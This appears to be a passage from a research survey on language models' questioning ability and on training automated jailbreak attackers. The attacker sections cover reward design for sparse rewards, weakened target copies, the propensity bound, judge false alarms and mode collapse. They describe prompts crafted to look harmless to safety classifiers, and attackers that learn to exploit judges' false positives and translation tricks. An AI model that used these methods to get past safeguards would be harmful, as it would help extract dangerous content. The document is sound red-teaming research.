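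Every asker played each pair of solvers ten times, for 1,900 sessions in all. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, hitting the gap in 44.9% of sessions. Qwen3.5-27B reached 37.4%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 37.2%, Qwen3.5-4B 27.2% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 25.2%. The weaker askers failed mostly because they wrote problems that were too easy. Even the best asker had trouble with pairs of strong solvers, where the gap is narrow and the problem has to be hard.

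These scores need some care, because 100% isn't a realistic ceiling. The solvers sample their answers, so each has some probability of getting a problem right. If those probabilities are a and b, and the two solvers answer independently, the chance that exactly one succeeds is

a(1 − b) + b(1 − a).

For two equally good solvers, this score can't exceed 50%, which it reaches when each has an even chance of solving the problem. It goes above 50% only when one solver is right more than half the time and the other less than half. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, for instance, it is 66%. So a score of 44.9% is closer to the achievable maximum than it looks, at least for evenly matched pairs. But an asker that reliably wrote problems each solver had an even chance of solving would score 50% on every pair without telling the solvers apart, and no model did that well.

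A further check tested whether the askers were adjusting to their solvers or just writing problems of one difficulty. Each asker wrote problems for an easy pair and a hard pair, and a separate small model tried to solve both sets. The strongest askers wrote substantially harder problems for the hard pair. The weaker askers' two sets differed little or not at all in difficulty, which suggests that these askers either learned little from the four probing rounds or couldn't act on what they learned.

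### Asking for the one missing fact

Ask-E can't fully separate poor question-asking from poor problem-solving, since a model that can't solve hard problems will also struggle to write them. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) separates the two more directly. It uses problems that had a definite solution until one necessary fact was removed. The model must pick, from a list, the question whose answer would make the problem solvable again.

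The problems covered grade-school maths, logic and planning. The logic problems gave rules about an imaginary person named Alice, such as that anyone who is jittery and strange is also stubborn, and the goal was to determine whether she had some other property. In the planning problems, the goal was to find the shortest way to rearrange a set of blocks whose starting position was only partly known. The maths problems had three or four options on average, while the logic and planning problems had around 40 each.

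The best models chose the right question for more than 90% of the maths problems. The best score on logic was 49.9%, from OpenAI's o1-preview, and the best on planning was 47.3%, from an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. A simple program that searched ten steps deep scored 99.8% on logic and 93.9% on planning. Systematic search works well on these problems, but the models apparently didn't do it.

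Li, Kim and Wang then put the missing fact back, had each model try to solve the completed problems, and kept only the ones it solved. If models asked bad questions because they didn't understand the problems, their scores for picking the right question should have risen sharply on the remaining problems. On planning, the Gemini model's score rose from 47.3% to 53.8%. On logic, scores barely changed. GPT-4o, for example, solved a completed version of every logic problem but still picked the right question only 27.4% of the time.

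The logic result is weaker than it first appears, because a model could often pass the filter by guessing. Each completed logic problem has a yes-or-no answer, and a model passed if it correctly answered any of the completed versions of an incomplete problem, of which there could be several. Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, passed on 1,101 of the 1,150 logic problems even though it almost never chose the right question. Planning gives better evidence, because a lucky guess rarely produces a valid plan. The Gemini model passed on 4,273 of 7,500 planning problems, but failed to identify the missing fact in nearly half of those.

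Models that solved more problems tended to choose better questions, but the relationship was modest. The rank correlation between the two abilities ranged from 0.22 to 0.40, where 0 means no relation and 1 means an identical ordering. Models were also weak at noticing that information was missing. In another version of the planning test, where about 42% of the problems lacked a fact, GPT-4o replied "not sure" to only 0.7% of them.

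All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The gap between solving problems and asking questions is more likely to have persisted than the scores, but only repeating the test would show whether it has.

### Telling bad questions from bad answers

*Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (Potash, 2026) separates the roles in another way. It tests 2026 models by having each one play a version of twenty questions with another copy of itself. The questioner sees the opening paragraphs of N Wikipedia articles, one of which is the secret target. The answerer sees only the target and replies yes or no. The questioner gets exactly log₂ N questions (ten for 1,024 articles) and then has to name the target.

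That budget leaves no slack. If a share p of the remaining articles fits the question, the answer carries

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits of information. An even split gives one bit, the maximum, and ten bits are just enough to single out one article in 1,024. A question that fits 22% of the articles gives only 0.76 bits. Ten such questions would leave about five candidates, and the final guess would be a lottery.

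Six models played 68 games each. Kimi K3 won 56, Gemini 3.8 Flash 55, Grok 4.6 51, GPT-5.6 Sol 49, GLM-5.3 45 and Claude Opus 5 28. To find out why games were lost, Potash had three language models judge whether each answer was right for the target and whether all the answers also fitted the article the questioner wrongly named. The answerer was at fault if any answer was wrong. If every answer was right but also fitted the wrong article, the questions had not distinguished the two articles.

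| Cause of the loss | Five leading models | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad questions | 52 games (62%) | 7 games (18%) |
| Bad answer | 30 games (36%) | 32 games (80%) |
| Wrong final guess despite good evidence | 2 games | 1 game |
| All lost games | 84 | 40 |

The five leading models failed more often at asking questions than at answering them. Claude Opus 5 lost mainly because it answered badly. In seven games where the article was about a person, it said no when asked whether the subject was an individual human being. A tester looking only at its win rate might have concluded that it can't ask questions. Claude Opus 5 also ranks at or near the top of general leaderboards, so a high overall score doesn't guarantee that a model will do well in this game.

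Larger sets of articles didn't make the questions noticeably worse. Among the five leading models, the estimated chance that a single question helped separate the target from the other articles as it should was 97.4% with 16 articles and 96.8% with 1,024. But a player needs four good questions with 16 articles and ten with 1,024, so an error rate of about 3% per question adds up over the longer game. The share of games lost because of bad questions rose from 10% to 27.5%.

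The models also differed in how they split the articles. Most questions were about the article's subject, such as whether it was a person or related to the United States. With 64 or more articles, GPT-5.6 Sol asked where the title fell in the alphabet in 26% of its questions, and Kimi K3 did so in 22%. This lets the questioner divide the articles exactly in half by counting titles, which is difficult to do by topic. The instructions didn't suggest this method, and the other four models rarely or never used it.

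During early trials, the questioner made a mistake that is probably more relevant to attackers. It asked whether a subject was associated with Spain rather than Italy, because Italy appeared in another candidate article. The answerer, which had only the Spanish article, had no context for the mention of Italy and said no. The questioner had failed to account for what the answerer could see. An explicit ban on such contrasts eliminated them from the 12 questions checked afterwards.

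With 68 games per model, the results hardly separate the five leaders. The judges were also language models, but they agreed on about 98% of individual judgements.

### Teaching models to ask

Weak questioning could mean that models lack something basic, or only that nobody trained them for it. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, provide the best evidence for the second explanation. Their assistant, Qwen3-8B, receives an incomplete request for an image and can question the user before it writes a full description. They define the value of a question as

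expected best result after hearing the answer − best result possible without asking.

For training, the team took 290 very detailed descriptions of photographs, removed between 1 and 15 details from each, and turned what was left into an ordinary request. A second model, which had the full description, played the user and answered only what the assistant asked. The reward was the share of removed details that appeared in the assistant's final description, so nobody had to rate the questions.

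When the assistant could ask one question for each missing detail, it recovered 27.7% of the details before training and 78.2% after. When it couldn't ask anything, it recovered 14.8% before training and 13.6% after. The gain therefore came from the conversation, not from better guesses about what people want in a picture.

Some of the gain from training came from longer questions. The trained assistants' questions were 22 to 37 words longer than the untrained model's, and a long question can cover more than one detail. When assistants decided for themselves when to stop, training raised recovery by 45 to 58 percentage points. After adjusting for the number of questions and the length of the questions, answers and final descriptions, the advantage was between 6 and 17 points. That adjustment is probably too large, since a description that contains more of the details will naturally be longer.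 Trained assistants that chose when to stop usually asked too few questions and recovered less than they did with a fixed number.

The skill carried over to conversations with people. In one study, 76 participants each tried to reproduce a photograph by describing it and answering the assistant's questions for as long as they liked. With the trained assistant, they answered an average of 2.8 questions per picture, compared with 4.9 with the untrained one, and the results resembled the photograph more closely. They also finished sooner, although they read and wrote more words in total.

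*Socratic Students* (Ambati, Niu and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in mathematics and programming. A small student model could ask a much larger teacher model five questions, and the teacher gave hints but not the final answer. For each turn, the team sampled several possible questions, tried each one on the teacher, and trained the student to prefer the question that most improved its chance of solving the problem. At best, this raised the share of problems solved within five attempts by roughly 50 percentage points in maths and 23 in coding. An untrained student also improved enormously by talking to the teacher, so much of the gain came from the hints. Training mainly reduced the number of turns needed, as trained students reached in two turns the level that untrained ones reached in five.

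Conversely, learning to ask can slightly improve answering. Pratt and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on the Ask-E task, using only solvers no better at maths than the model itself. A problem that exactly one solver got right earned 1 point, one that was too easy earned 0.2, and one that was too hard lost 0.2. The model never received feedback on its own answers. It got better at writing such problems in all three training runs. Its average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 44.9% on a set of 400 olympiad-style problems and from 54.2% to 57.2% on the 30 problems of a 2025 competition, but fell from 68.1% to 67.4% on 90 older competition problems. The changes are small, and so are most of the tests, but the results fit Pratt and colleagues' view that calibrating a question exercises the skills needed to solve it.

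### Attack success follows general ability

All the askers so far had cooperative partners. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) studied the adversarial case with more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The 22 attackers were open-weight models without special training in attacking. The success rate was the share of 50 harmful goals that an attacker achieved within 25 attempts, using whichever of four published methods worked best.

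The attackers' average success rose almost in a straight line with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, with a rank correlation above 0.8. MMLU-Pro only tests answering, so this is strong evidence that answering and attacking improve together. The correlation was strongest for social-science subjects, such as psychology, and weaker for science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that persuasion draws on some of the same knowledge as the social-science questions. However, all the scores rise together in more capable models, so the correlation doesn't establish what causes the attackers' success.

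The target's ability mattered just as much. The team expressed the gap between the two models as

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score),

where logit(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. For the typical target, the success rate followed

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

An attacker that scores 62% on the exam is about as able as the strongest one in the study. The formula predicts that it would succeed on 71% of goals against a target that scores 38%, 31% against an equally able target, and only 7% against one that scores 82%. A fixed attacker, including a human one, would therefore succeed less often as targets improve. The gap in scores isn't the only factor, since four early Llama models were much harder to break than their exam scores suggested, probably because of heavier safety training.

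This is compatible with the finding that better assistants don't make better simulated users, because the two experiments tested different skills. Naous and colleagues measured resemblance to real users, who are often vague and stop early. The attackers in the other study had instructions that described known strategies, saw the target's reply and a judge's feedback after each attempt, and could revise. Assistant training does teach models to follow instructions and learn from feedback.

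The formula also applies only to models that haven't been trained to attack. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that a weak model with such training could do far better than its exam score implies, but add that trained attackers often do poorly against newer targets. The investigator attackers had already shown both effects, beating a larger model they had trained against but mostly failing against closed models.

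### How far the two abilities overlap

Asking and answering are different abilities, though both draw on the same knowledge. Training Qwen3-8B to ask questions nearly tripled how much it learned from users without changing how well it guessed unaided, which would be very unlikely if the two were one ability. Scores for the two tend to rise together across models, but shared knowledge is enough to explain this, since a model that knows little about a subject will be bad at both.

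Asking good questions seems to require a judgement that skill at answering doesn't supply, about what the other party knows, how it will read the question and which of its possible replies would be informative. In reverse question answering, the models failed before this judgement mattered, because they wrote questions that didn't have the required answer. In Ask-E and the Wikipedia game, most questions were valid, but the models misjudged the solvers or asked questions that didn't distinguish between two articles. A developer choosing an attacker would therefore do well to start with a capable model, but shouldn't expect capability to replace training.

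Training worked well in these experiments partly because the user answered questions truthfully. Qwen3-8B recovered more than a quarter of the missing details even before training, so some of its early attempts earned more reward than others, and it could learn from the difference. When a target refuses nearly everything, promising questions earn the same zero reward as hopeless ones.

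## Learning when almost every attempt fails

Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) found in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* that a well-defended target can leave an attacker with nothing to learn from. They wanted an attacker that could get instructions for making illegal drugs, explosives or chemical weapons from two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. For each model they chose four substances for which about 5,100 attempts had produced no full success. Copies of the models with weakened refusals readily gave the instructions, so the originals could give them but refused. Zero full successes in 5,100 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.06%.

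The team then trained a nine-billion-parameter attacker directly against the original models. Each run had 400 updates of 64 prompts each, or 25,600 attempts. They ran Gemma with and without reasoning as separate targets, which made twelve combinations of target and substance. In eleven of the twelve, the trained attacker never succeeded in later tests.

The attacker's own refusals explain little of the failure. An attacker gets no reward when it refuses to write a prompt, and this one initially refused 91.8% of harmful requests in a separate test. But the team had reduced that rate to 1.6% before the direct training began.

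### Comparing attempts within a group

Most of the recent attackers learn through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the family of methods that the bank's trainer belongs to. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains an extra model to predict how much reward to expect, and reinforces outputs that beat the prediction. The extra model takes a lot of compute, as *PISmith* (2026) notes. GRPO does without it and, like the bank's trainer, calculates a prompt's advantage as its reward minus its group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. A cap limits how much any one update can gain by changing a probability.

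If one prompt in a group of 16 gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the successful prompt has an advantage of √15, or about 3.9. In a group where half the prompts succeed, each success has an advantage of only 1. GRPO therefore gives a rare success a lot of weight, but a group whose rewards are all equal, as when every prompt fails, provides no training signal.

When each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that a group of G prompts contains at least one success is

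1 − (1 − p)^G.

For groups of 16, this gives:

| Success rate per attempt | Groups with at least one success | Average number of groups per useful one |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% (Gopher) | 45% | 2 |
| 1% | 15% | 7 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 63 |
| 0.05% | 0.8% | 125 |

Larger groups don't solve this, because the first success takes 1/p attempts on average however the trainer divides them up.

Papers disagree on how well GRPO copes with sparse rewards. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) and *Learning to Inject* (2026) both present it as a good fit. *Learning to Inject* argues that comparing attempts within a group gives a useful signal even when all the rewards are low, which is true if the low rewards differ from one another. *PISmith* treats sparse rewards as a basic limitation of attackers trained this way. This is correct when the reward is either 0 or 1, because if every attempt in a group fails, the rewards are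 identical and comparing them gives no signal.

A lack of successes can also lead the attacker to pursue the wrong aims. Attackers are often rewarded for secondary aims, such as writing varied prompts or staying on topic. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) observed in *AUTO-RT* that when the judge rates nearly every reply safe, the attacker starts to optimise those aims instead. GRPO could make this worse, since dividing by a tiny standard deviation turns trivial differences in a secondary reward into full-sized advantages. The constant of 0.1 that the bank adds to the divisor limits that effect. To prevent the problem, *AUTO-RT* checks the secondary aims first. A prompt that fails any of them gets a penalty and is never sent to the target, while a prompt that passes them all earns only the score for the target's reply.

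### Crediting the right turn

Many attacks take several turns, and the target may give a harmful reply only in the last one. The trainer then has to decide which of the attacker's messages to reward. According to *MJ* (2026), some turns make immediate progress, while others set up context that helps only several turns later.

Suppose a five-turn conversation earns a reward of 1 after the last turn. If the trainer credits each message only with its immediate result, the first four get nothing, including any that made the success possible. If it gives all five the full reward, an idle message gets as much credit as the decisive one. A common compromise multiplies the reward by a discount factor for each turn of delay. With a factor of 0.9, the five messages get 0.66, 0.73, 0.81, 0.90 and 1. An idle message still gets credit, and training can correct that only over many conversations, including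 both successes and failures that contain similar messages. When most attempts fail, there are few such successes to compare with the failures.

*MJ* adapts GRPO by giving each turn its own advantage, which combines immediate and future credit. *There are Levels to It* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2025) instead divides the attacker into two models. The high-level model receives the goal and the conversation so far, then writes a guide for the next message, such as a persona to adopt. The low-level model receives the guide and the conversation, but not the goal, and writes the message.

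For each turn, the high-level model's immediate reward is

R(target's reply) − R(attacker's message),

where R is the probability that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, assigns to the label "unsafe". The subtraction favours messages that look harmless but draw harmful replies. A further model, the critic, learns to estimate how much reward the rest of the conversation will bring. Its discounted estimate is added to the immediate reward, so a quiet opening can earn credit before the conversation has succeeded.

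The low-level model gets credit for individual tokens. After the target replies, the trainer blanks out a token in the attacker's message and measures how much the message's score falls. The trainer also blanks out pairs, because a sentence with two hostile verbs still reads as hostile when only one is removed. A message of 50 tokens has 1,225 pairs, so to save computing power the trainer considers only the tokens that receive the most attention in Llama Guard, the classifier that scores the message. Ten such tokens would make 45 pairs. Because the target never answers the altered messages, the drop in score reflects a token's effect on the classifier, which may differ from its effect on the target.

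Belaire and colleagues tested the parts separately against Llama-3.1 8B, measuring the share of harmful goals that the attacker achieved within five turns. Without training, it achieved 2.1%. A low-level model trained on its own achieved 31.2%. With both levels in place, training only the high-level model gave 40.7%, training only the low-level model gave 47.0%, and training both gave 75.2%. The target received only the latest message in these tests. When it received the whole conversation, as a real chatbot would, the full method's rate fell to 62.5%. Splitting the attacker clearly helped, but it required training two models, each with a critic, and running the classifier many times per message. Because the untrained attacker already achieved 2.1% of its goals, the experiment doesn't show that the method could start learning against the targets that Burzyński and colleagues chose.

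### Easier places to start

Training an attacker to imitate examples before using reinforcement learning can give it early successes. *Jailbreak-R1* does this, much as the DeepMind team did with Gopher. But the attacker then begins with strategies that somebody has already found.

Another approach is to add a weakened copy of the target. *AUTO-RT* fine-tuned a copy on harmful examples until it refused less often, and sent every prompt to both models. A prompt that breaks neither model earns 0, one that breaks only the copy earns 1, and one that breaks both earns 2. If four prompts in a group break only the copy and the rest break neither, the rewards still differ, so the attacker can learn.

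The table gives some of the team's results. Each figure is the average success rate of a method's 100 best strategies on harmful goals it hadn't trained on. The team chose those 100 by how well they did on these same goals, so all the figures for trained or prompted attackers are somewhat inflated.

| Target | Asking directly | Four examples, no training | Imitating successes | Reinforcement learning | *AUTO-RT* |
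|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 24.8% | 29.6% | 36.9% | 32.0% | 56.4% |
| Vicuna 13B | 16.6% | 20.8% | 36.1% | 17.8% | 55.4% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.5% | 6.8% | 6.7% | 0.5% | 13.5% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 1.3% | 5.9% | 6.8% | 2.1% | 11.0% |

The models tested date from 2023. Against the Llama models, ordinary reinforcement learning did worse than an untrained attacker with four examples in its prompt, and against the smaller one it did no better than asking directly. Imitation did well, but its strategies were very similar to one another. On Llama 2 7B Chat, their average similarity was 0.90, compared with 0.54 for reinforcement learning and 0.46 for *AUTO-RT*.

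Training against a weakened copy can also favour the wrong prompts. Suppose one prompt always breaks the copy but never the target. Another breaks the copy 45% of the time and the target 40% of the time, and it breaks the target only when it also breaks the copy. The first prompt gets an average reward of 1 and the second gets 0.85, so training would favour the first, even though it is useless against the target. The team acknowledges that its reward can change which attacker comes out best, so the choice of copy matters.

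To choose which weakened copy of the target model to use, the researchers made a series of ever weaker copies and tried the same prompts on all of them. Normally, a prompt that breaks one copy should also break every weaker one. For each prompt, they looked for the first copy that the prompt broke even though it failed to break a weaker one. They then used the last copy before such reversals became common. Beyond that point, breaking the copy is weaker evidence that a prompt is close to breaking the target.

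*PISmith* describes a related attacker, RL-Hammer, which trains against an undefended and a defended target at the same time. RL-Hammer needed more resources to train and still did poorly on hard benchmarks, though this comparison comes from a paper promoting a rival method. A developer can also weaken the target and then restore its defences step by step. In experiments by Burzyński and colleagues, this approach beat direct training in all twelve combinations.

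The attacker can also search before it submits anything. In OpenAI's GPT‑Red, the attacker writes a draft, sends it to the target through a tool, reads the result and revises. Only the final version earns a reward. Even if the attacker only tried 20 independent drafts, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and submitted one that worked, its chance per scored attempt would be 2%. A group of 16 scored attempts would then contain a success 27% of the time instead of 1.6%. OpenAI found that revising drafts worked better than the same number of independent tries. However, each reward then requires 20 runs of the target, and assigning credit is more complicated because training has to reinforce a whole search.

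### Scores that tell one failure from another

The methods described so far try to produce more successes. Others score failed attempts more finely, so that the attacker can learn which ones came closest to succeeding.

Li and colleagues based the reward on the probability that the target would give a desired reply. This method requires the target's token probabilities and, in its simplest form, a fixed reply to aim for. Developers testing their own models have these probabilities, and GPT‑Red often receives them after it queries a target, but outsiders testing a commercial chatbot usually don't have them.

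A judge can give graded scores using only the text. In GPT‑Red's training on harmful requests, the judge uses a rubric to measure how close a reply comes to the most harmful answer possible. Burzyński and colleagues scored replies from 0 to 100 on six criteria for useful detail, and gave no credit for refusals or general discussion. This distinguishes partial answers from full ones, but sixteen refusals would still all score zero. A graded score can also reward an attacker that keeps getting partial answers and never gets a full one. With Burzyński and colleagues' best method, 97.5% of attempts on one substance drew replies that met at least one criterion, but only 0.4% drew replies that met all six.

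*Learning to Inject* adds to its reward a comparison between each new attack and the best one found so far, so the trainer can rank attacks even when none has worked. This helps only if the comparison favors the failed attack that came closer to success, and two refusals may contain very little evidence of which one did.

### The propensity bound

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, combined a modified target with probability scoring in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025). The paper's propensity bound is a lower limit on how often and how strongly a target's replies show a behaviour.

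In Burzyński and colleagues' version, the judge's score S runs from −100 for a refusal to 0 for a reply that meets every criterion. For a prompt x, the tester's goal is to raise the average of exp(λS) over the target's replies, where λ sets the weight of the judge's score. At their setting of λ = 1.1, a perfect reply contributes 1, while a reply one grade lower contributes less than one hundred-millionth. The average is therefore almost the same as the probability of a perfect reply, so measuring it by running the target would mean waiting for one to occur.

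The method draws replies from a modified model that shows the behaviour more readily. Write p(y|x) for the target's probability of a reply y and q(y|x) for the modified model's. Weighting each of the modified model's replies by p/q corrects for the change of model, because replies that q produces too often count for less. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, a result known as Jensen's inequality. This gives

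log(average of exp(λS) over the target's replies) ≥ average over the modified model's replies of [λS + log p(y|x) − log q(y|x)].

The right-hand side is the propensity bound. The trainer estimates it for a prompt by drawing one reply from the modified model, scoring that reply with the judge, and computing its probability under the target.

Suppose the modified model gives the same perfect reply half the time to each of two prompts. The original target would give that reply once in a million tries to the first prompt and once in a billion to the second. The reply earns ln(10⁻⁶) − ln(0.5) = −13.1 for the first prompt and −20.0 for the second, so the first prompt has a clear advantage. Running the original target sixteen times on each prompt would almost certainly produce only refusals, which would not show which prompt is better.

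A later version also takes one reply from the original target and uses the larger of the two rewards, minus log 2. Subtracting log 2 keeps the result a lower bound, because the average of two positive numbers is at least half the larger one. Once the attacker begins to succeed, the reward can come from the target's own replies.

Transluce used the bound to train attackers against open-weight models such as Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3. The attackers wrote realistic prompts and, according to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, found models that encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming messages.

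The method needs the target's probabilities and a suitable modified model. It can also badly underestimate a prompt if the target would show the behaviour in different words from those the modified model uses. In long replies, the differences in log-probability add up over tokens. If each token in a 500-token reply is typically 20% less probable under the target, the total is about −112, slightly larger in size than the 110 points between a refusal and a perfect score at λ = 1.1. A small change in λ can therefore change what the attacker learns. Burzyński and colleagues tried a range of settings on a thirteenth combination. The best setting had a success rate of 19.9%, the next best had 0.8%, and the rest had zero.

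Even with the best setting, the bound largely failed when each attacker had only one substance to ask about. Only one of the twelve combinations had a success rate above 1%. In 40 of 48 such runs, the attacker never stopped refusing to write prompts. Raising the group size from 64 to 256 didn't help. When the team removed the refusals beforehand, only one of three runs had any success, with a rate of 7.8%.

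The results were very different when one attacker trained on eight substances at once. The table gives its success rates on 39 substances it had not trained on.

| Training method | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Directly against the target | 7.0% | 56.4% |
| Propensity bound | 60.0% | 62.8% |
| Defences restored step by step | 44.2% | 54.3% |

Burzyński and colleagues suggest, following Transluce, that the attacker learns skills from easier goals that it can use on harder ones. This would explain why direct training worked so well against gpt-oss-120b, which gave up many of the 47 substances without any specialised training. Gemma gave up fewer this way, and the bound made much more difference there. A tester with a single hard goal might therefore gain more from adding related easy goals than from refining the reward. The team didn't test what makes a good mixture of goals,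 and each run with several goals cost about $200, compared with $50 for a run with one.

### Scoring the prompt alone

*Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) removes the target model from training. The attacker's reward is 1 if Llama Guard classifies its prompt as unsafe and 0 otherwise, so it can earn reward even for prompts that a target would refuse. Training also takes less compute because it doesn't require running the target, and the trained attackers aren't specialized to one model's weaknesses.

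The drawback is that an unsafe prompt may not be effective. A blunt request for something harmful earns the reward because Llama Guard classifies it as unsafe, but a well-defended target will refuse it. Belaire and colleagues want messages that look safe, so they subtract the quantity that Ziakas and colleagues reward. Both methods can succeed in their own tests, but a reward based only on the prompt gives the attacker no reason to find the innocent-looking questions that a tester would be least likely to think of.

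*Red-Bandit* uses the target's replies only after training, to choose among ten attackers trained in different styles. It succeeded against GPT‑4o on 93.3% of harmful requests within ten tries each, but this counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, including evasive or useless ones. On a different set of goals, where a trained classifier judged the replies, the success rate against Llama 2 7B within ten tries was 69.0% at best. These results are good evidence that the method works on older models, but weak evidence about the targets for which rewards are sparsest.

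### When most rewards are mistakes

The judge's false positives also matter more when successes are rare. Suppose 0.1% of attempts succeed, and the judge catches all of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 100,000 attempts, it rewards 100 real failures of the target and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of the rewards are correct. At Gopher's rate of 3.7%, about 79% of the same judge's rewards would be correct. As the target improves and fails less often, the judge therefore has to become more accurate to keep the same share of rewards correct.

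The judge's errors also make the lack of signal harder to notice. With this judge, about 16% of groups of 16 attempts would contain a reward, ten times the share that contain a real success. A false alarm that is the only reward in its group gets an advantage of 3.9, the same as a single real success would.

Judges tend to repeat the same mistakes, so their false alarms can push the attacker consistently toward particular prompts. If the false alarms fell on prompts at random, they would mostly just slow its training. Suppose that a certain phrasing draws harmless replies that the judge wrongly flags 30% of the time. An attacker that happens to use it earns a reward about 300 times as often as it would from real successes. Each update then makes the phrasing more common, until nearly every prompt contains it. The reward curve rises just as it would after a real discovery, and only someone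 who reads the conversations will notice the difference.

An attacker can cheat even when the judge reads a reply correctly. For example, a prompt might contain forbidden material and ask the target to translate it, so that the reply is harmful but reveals nothing new. When training GPT‑Red on harmful requests, OpenAI rejects such attacks, along with any that don't resemble a plausible conversation. Attacks that break the rules of the scenario, for example by altering material a real attacker couldn't reach, earn zero. When the attacker has to cause a violation of one specific policy, Liu and colleagues at the bank use an "attribution veto" alongside the graded score.

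Each of these filters removes some rewards, which makes the signal sparser. Burzyński and colleagues reduce this problem in their propensity-bound runs. A prompt that fails their validity check gets the lowest judge score but keeps the part of the reward based on probabilities, so even invalid prompts can be compared.

They also measured how consistent judges are. Their judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored 1,024 prompts and replies twice and gave the same pass-or-fail verdict 92.9% of the time. Five other models agreed with its first verdict in 77.7% to 89.6% of cases. When gpt-oss-120b was also the target, all five were stricter than it was, which suggests that it favoured its own replies. These figures come from successful attackers, whose targets often produced detailed answers that were hard to grade. A plain refusal is much easier to recognise, so the figures don't measure the false-alarm rate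 early in training.

The choice of judge also affects how good the attacker becomes. When Belaire and colleagues trained the same attacker with four different safety classifiers as the judge, its success rate ranged from 62.2% to 75.2%.

### Checking with several judges

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, uses a fast judge to score replies during an attack, and these scores guide the attack. Afterwards, five models from five different companies review every apparent success, which counts only if at least four of them independently classify the reply as harmful.

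If the five judges each had a 1% error rate and their errors were independent, four or more would wrongly agree about once in 20 million cases. But a reply that fooled the first judge is likely to be confusing, so the five judges may well make the same mistake. If each of them repeats it half the time, the panel lets through about 187 of the 999 false alarms in the earlier example. If each recognises a real success 90% of the time, the panel keeps 92 of the 100 real successes. The share of real successes rises from 9% to about a third, which is a large improvement but still leaves most of the apparent successes false. The panel also can't recover any success that the first judge missed.

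Checking afterwards corrects the reported success rate, but it doesn't undo the effect of training the attacker on false rewards. To prevent that, the panel has to check attempts during training. This should be practical with a yes-or-no reward, because only flagged attempts need a second look. In a run of 25,600 attempts with the error rates above, the first judge would flag about 280, so getting five more opinions on each would take about 1,400 extra calls. The number of calls grows as the attacker improves, and a graded reward needs more checking because every score above zero can influence training.

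## Why reward training settles on a few attacks

Once an attacker begins to succeed, it has something to learn from, but it usually learns to repeat itself. This is partly because training maximises expected reward, which does not depend on how many different prompts contribute to it. If p(x) is the probability that the attacker writes prompt x, and r(x) is the average reward for that prompt, the expected reward is the sum of p(x) × r(x) over all possible prompts.

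Suppose a thousand different prompts always make the target fail. An attacker has an expected reward of 1 whether it writes only one of them, all thousand equally often, or any mixture in between. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, describes the objective as completely flat across all these attackers, so it does not push training from one toward another.

Exact ties are probably rare in red teaming, because targets sample their replies and few prompts work every time. Suppose one prompt works 95% of the time and the other 999 work 94% of the time. Repeating the best prompt earns 0.95 on average, and using all thousand equally earns 0.94001. The attacker now maximizes its expected reward by writing only the best prompt, although a tester would gladly give up one percentage point to learn about the other 999.

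### How an early success takes over

A flat objective does not stop an attacker from narrowing, and the way training samples prompts pushes it to narrow. In a batch of K prompts, an attack written with probability p appears K × p times on average. GRPO gives every success in a group the same advantage, so a successful attack that appears more often gets more total reinforcement. Its probability rises, and it appears even more often in the next batch.

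Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, work this out for a model that simply picks from a list of outcomes. Each outcome has an adjustable score z, and the model picks it with a probability proportional to e^z. When training follows the gradient of expected reward, each score changes at the rate p × a, where a is the outcome's reward minus the current average reward. For two outcomes i and j, this gives

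rate of change of ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

Suppose attacks A and B always work and everything else the attacker writes fails. If the attacker writes A 6% of the time and B 3% of the time, the average reward is 0.09, so both attacks have an advantage of 0.91. But A's score rises at a rate of 0.055 and B's at 0.027, so the gap between them widens even though B works just as well.

When A and B earn equal rewards, A's lead grows more and more slowly, because the average reward approaches 1 as failures disappear and the advantage of both attacks shrinks towards 0. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable and that the ratio grows exponentially, which overstates the speed in this case. If A and B started with exactly the same probability, the equation would give no drift.

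In real training, chance decides between outputs that are equally likely and earn the same reward. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, used GRPO without a KL penalty to train a small model to choose from a fixed list in which three outputs were correct. When one correct output started out more likely than the others, it ended up with nearly all the probability. When the correct outputs started out equally likely, whichever happened to be overrepresented in the samples gained probability until training settled on it.

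An attack is unlikely to recover once its probability falls well below 1/K. Most batches don't contain it, so it gets no reinforcement from them, and it still loses probability whenever other attacks gain because probabilities have to add up to one. Lochab and colleagues call this stage irreversible. It may be less final in a real language model, since training on one prompt also changes the probability of similar ones. They partly allow for this by treating each "output" as a cluster of answers that share a strategy.

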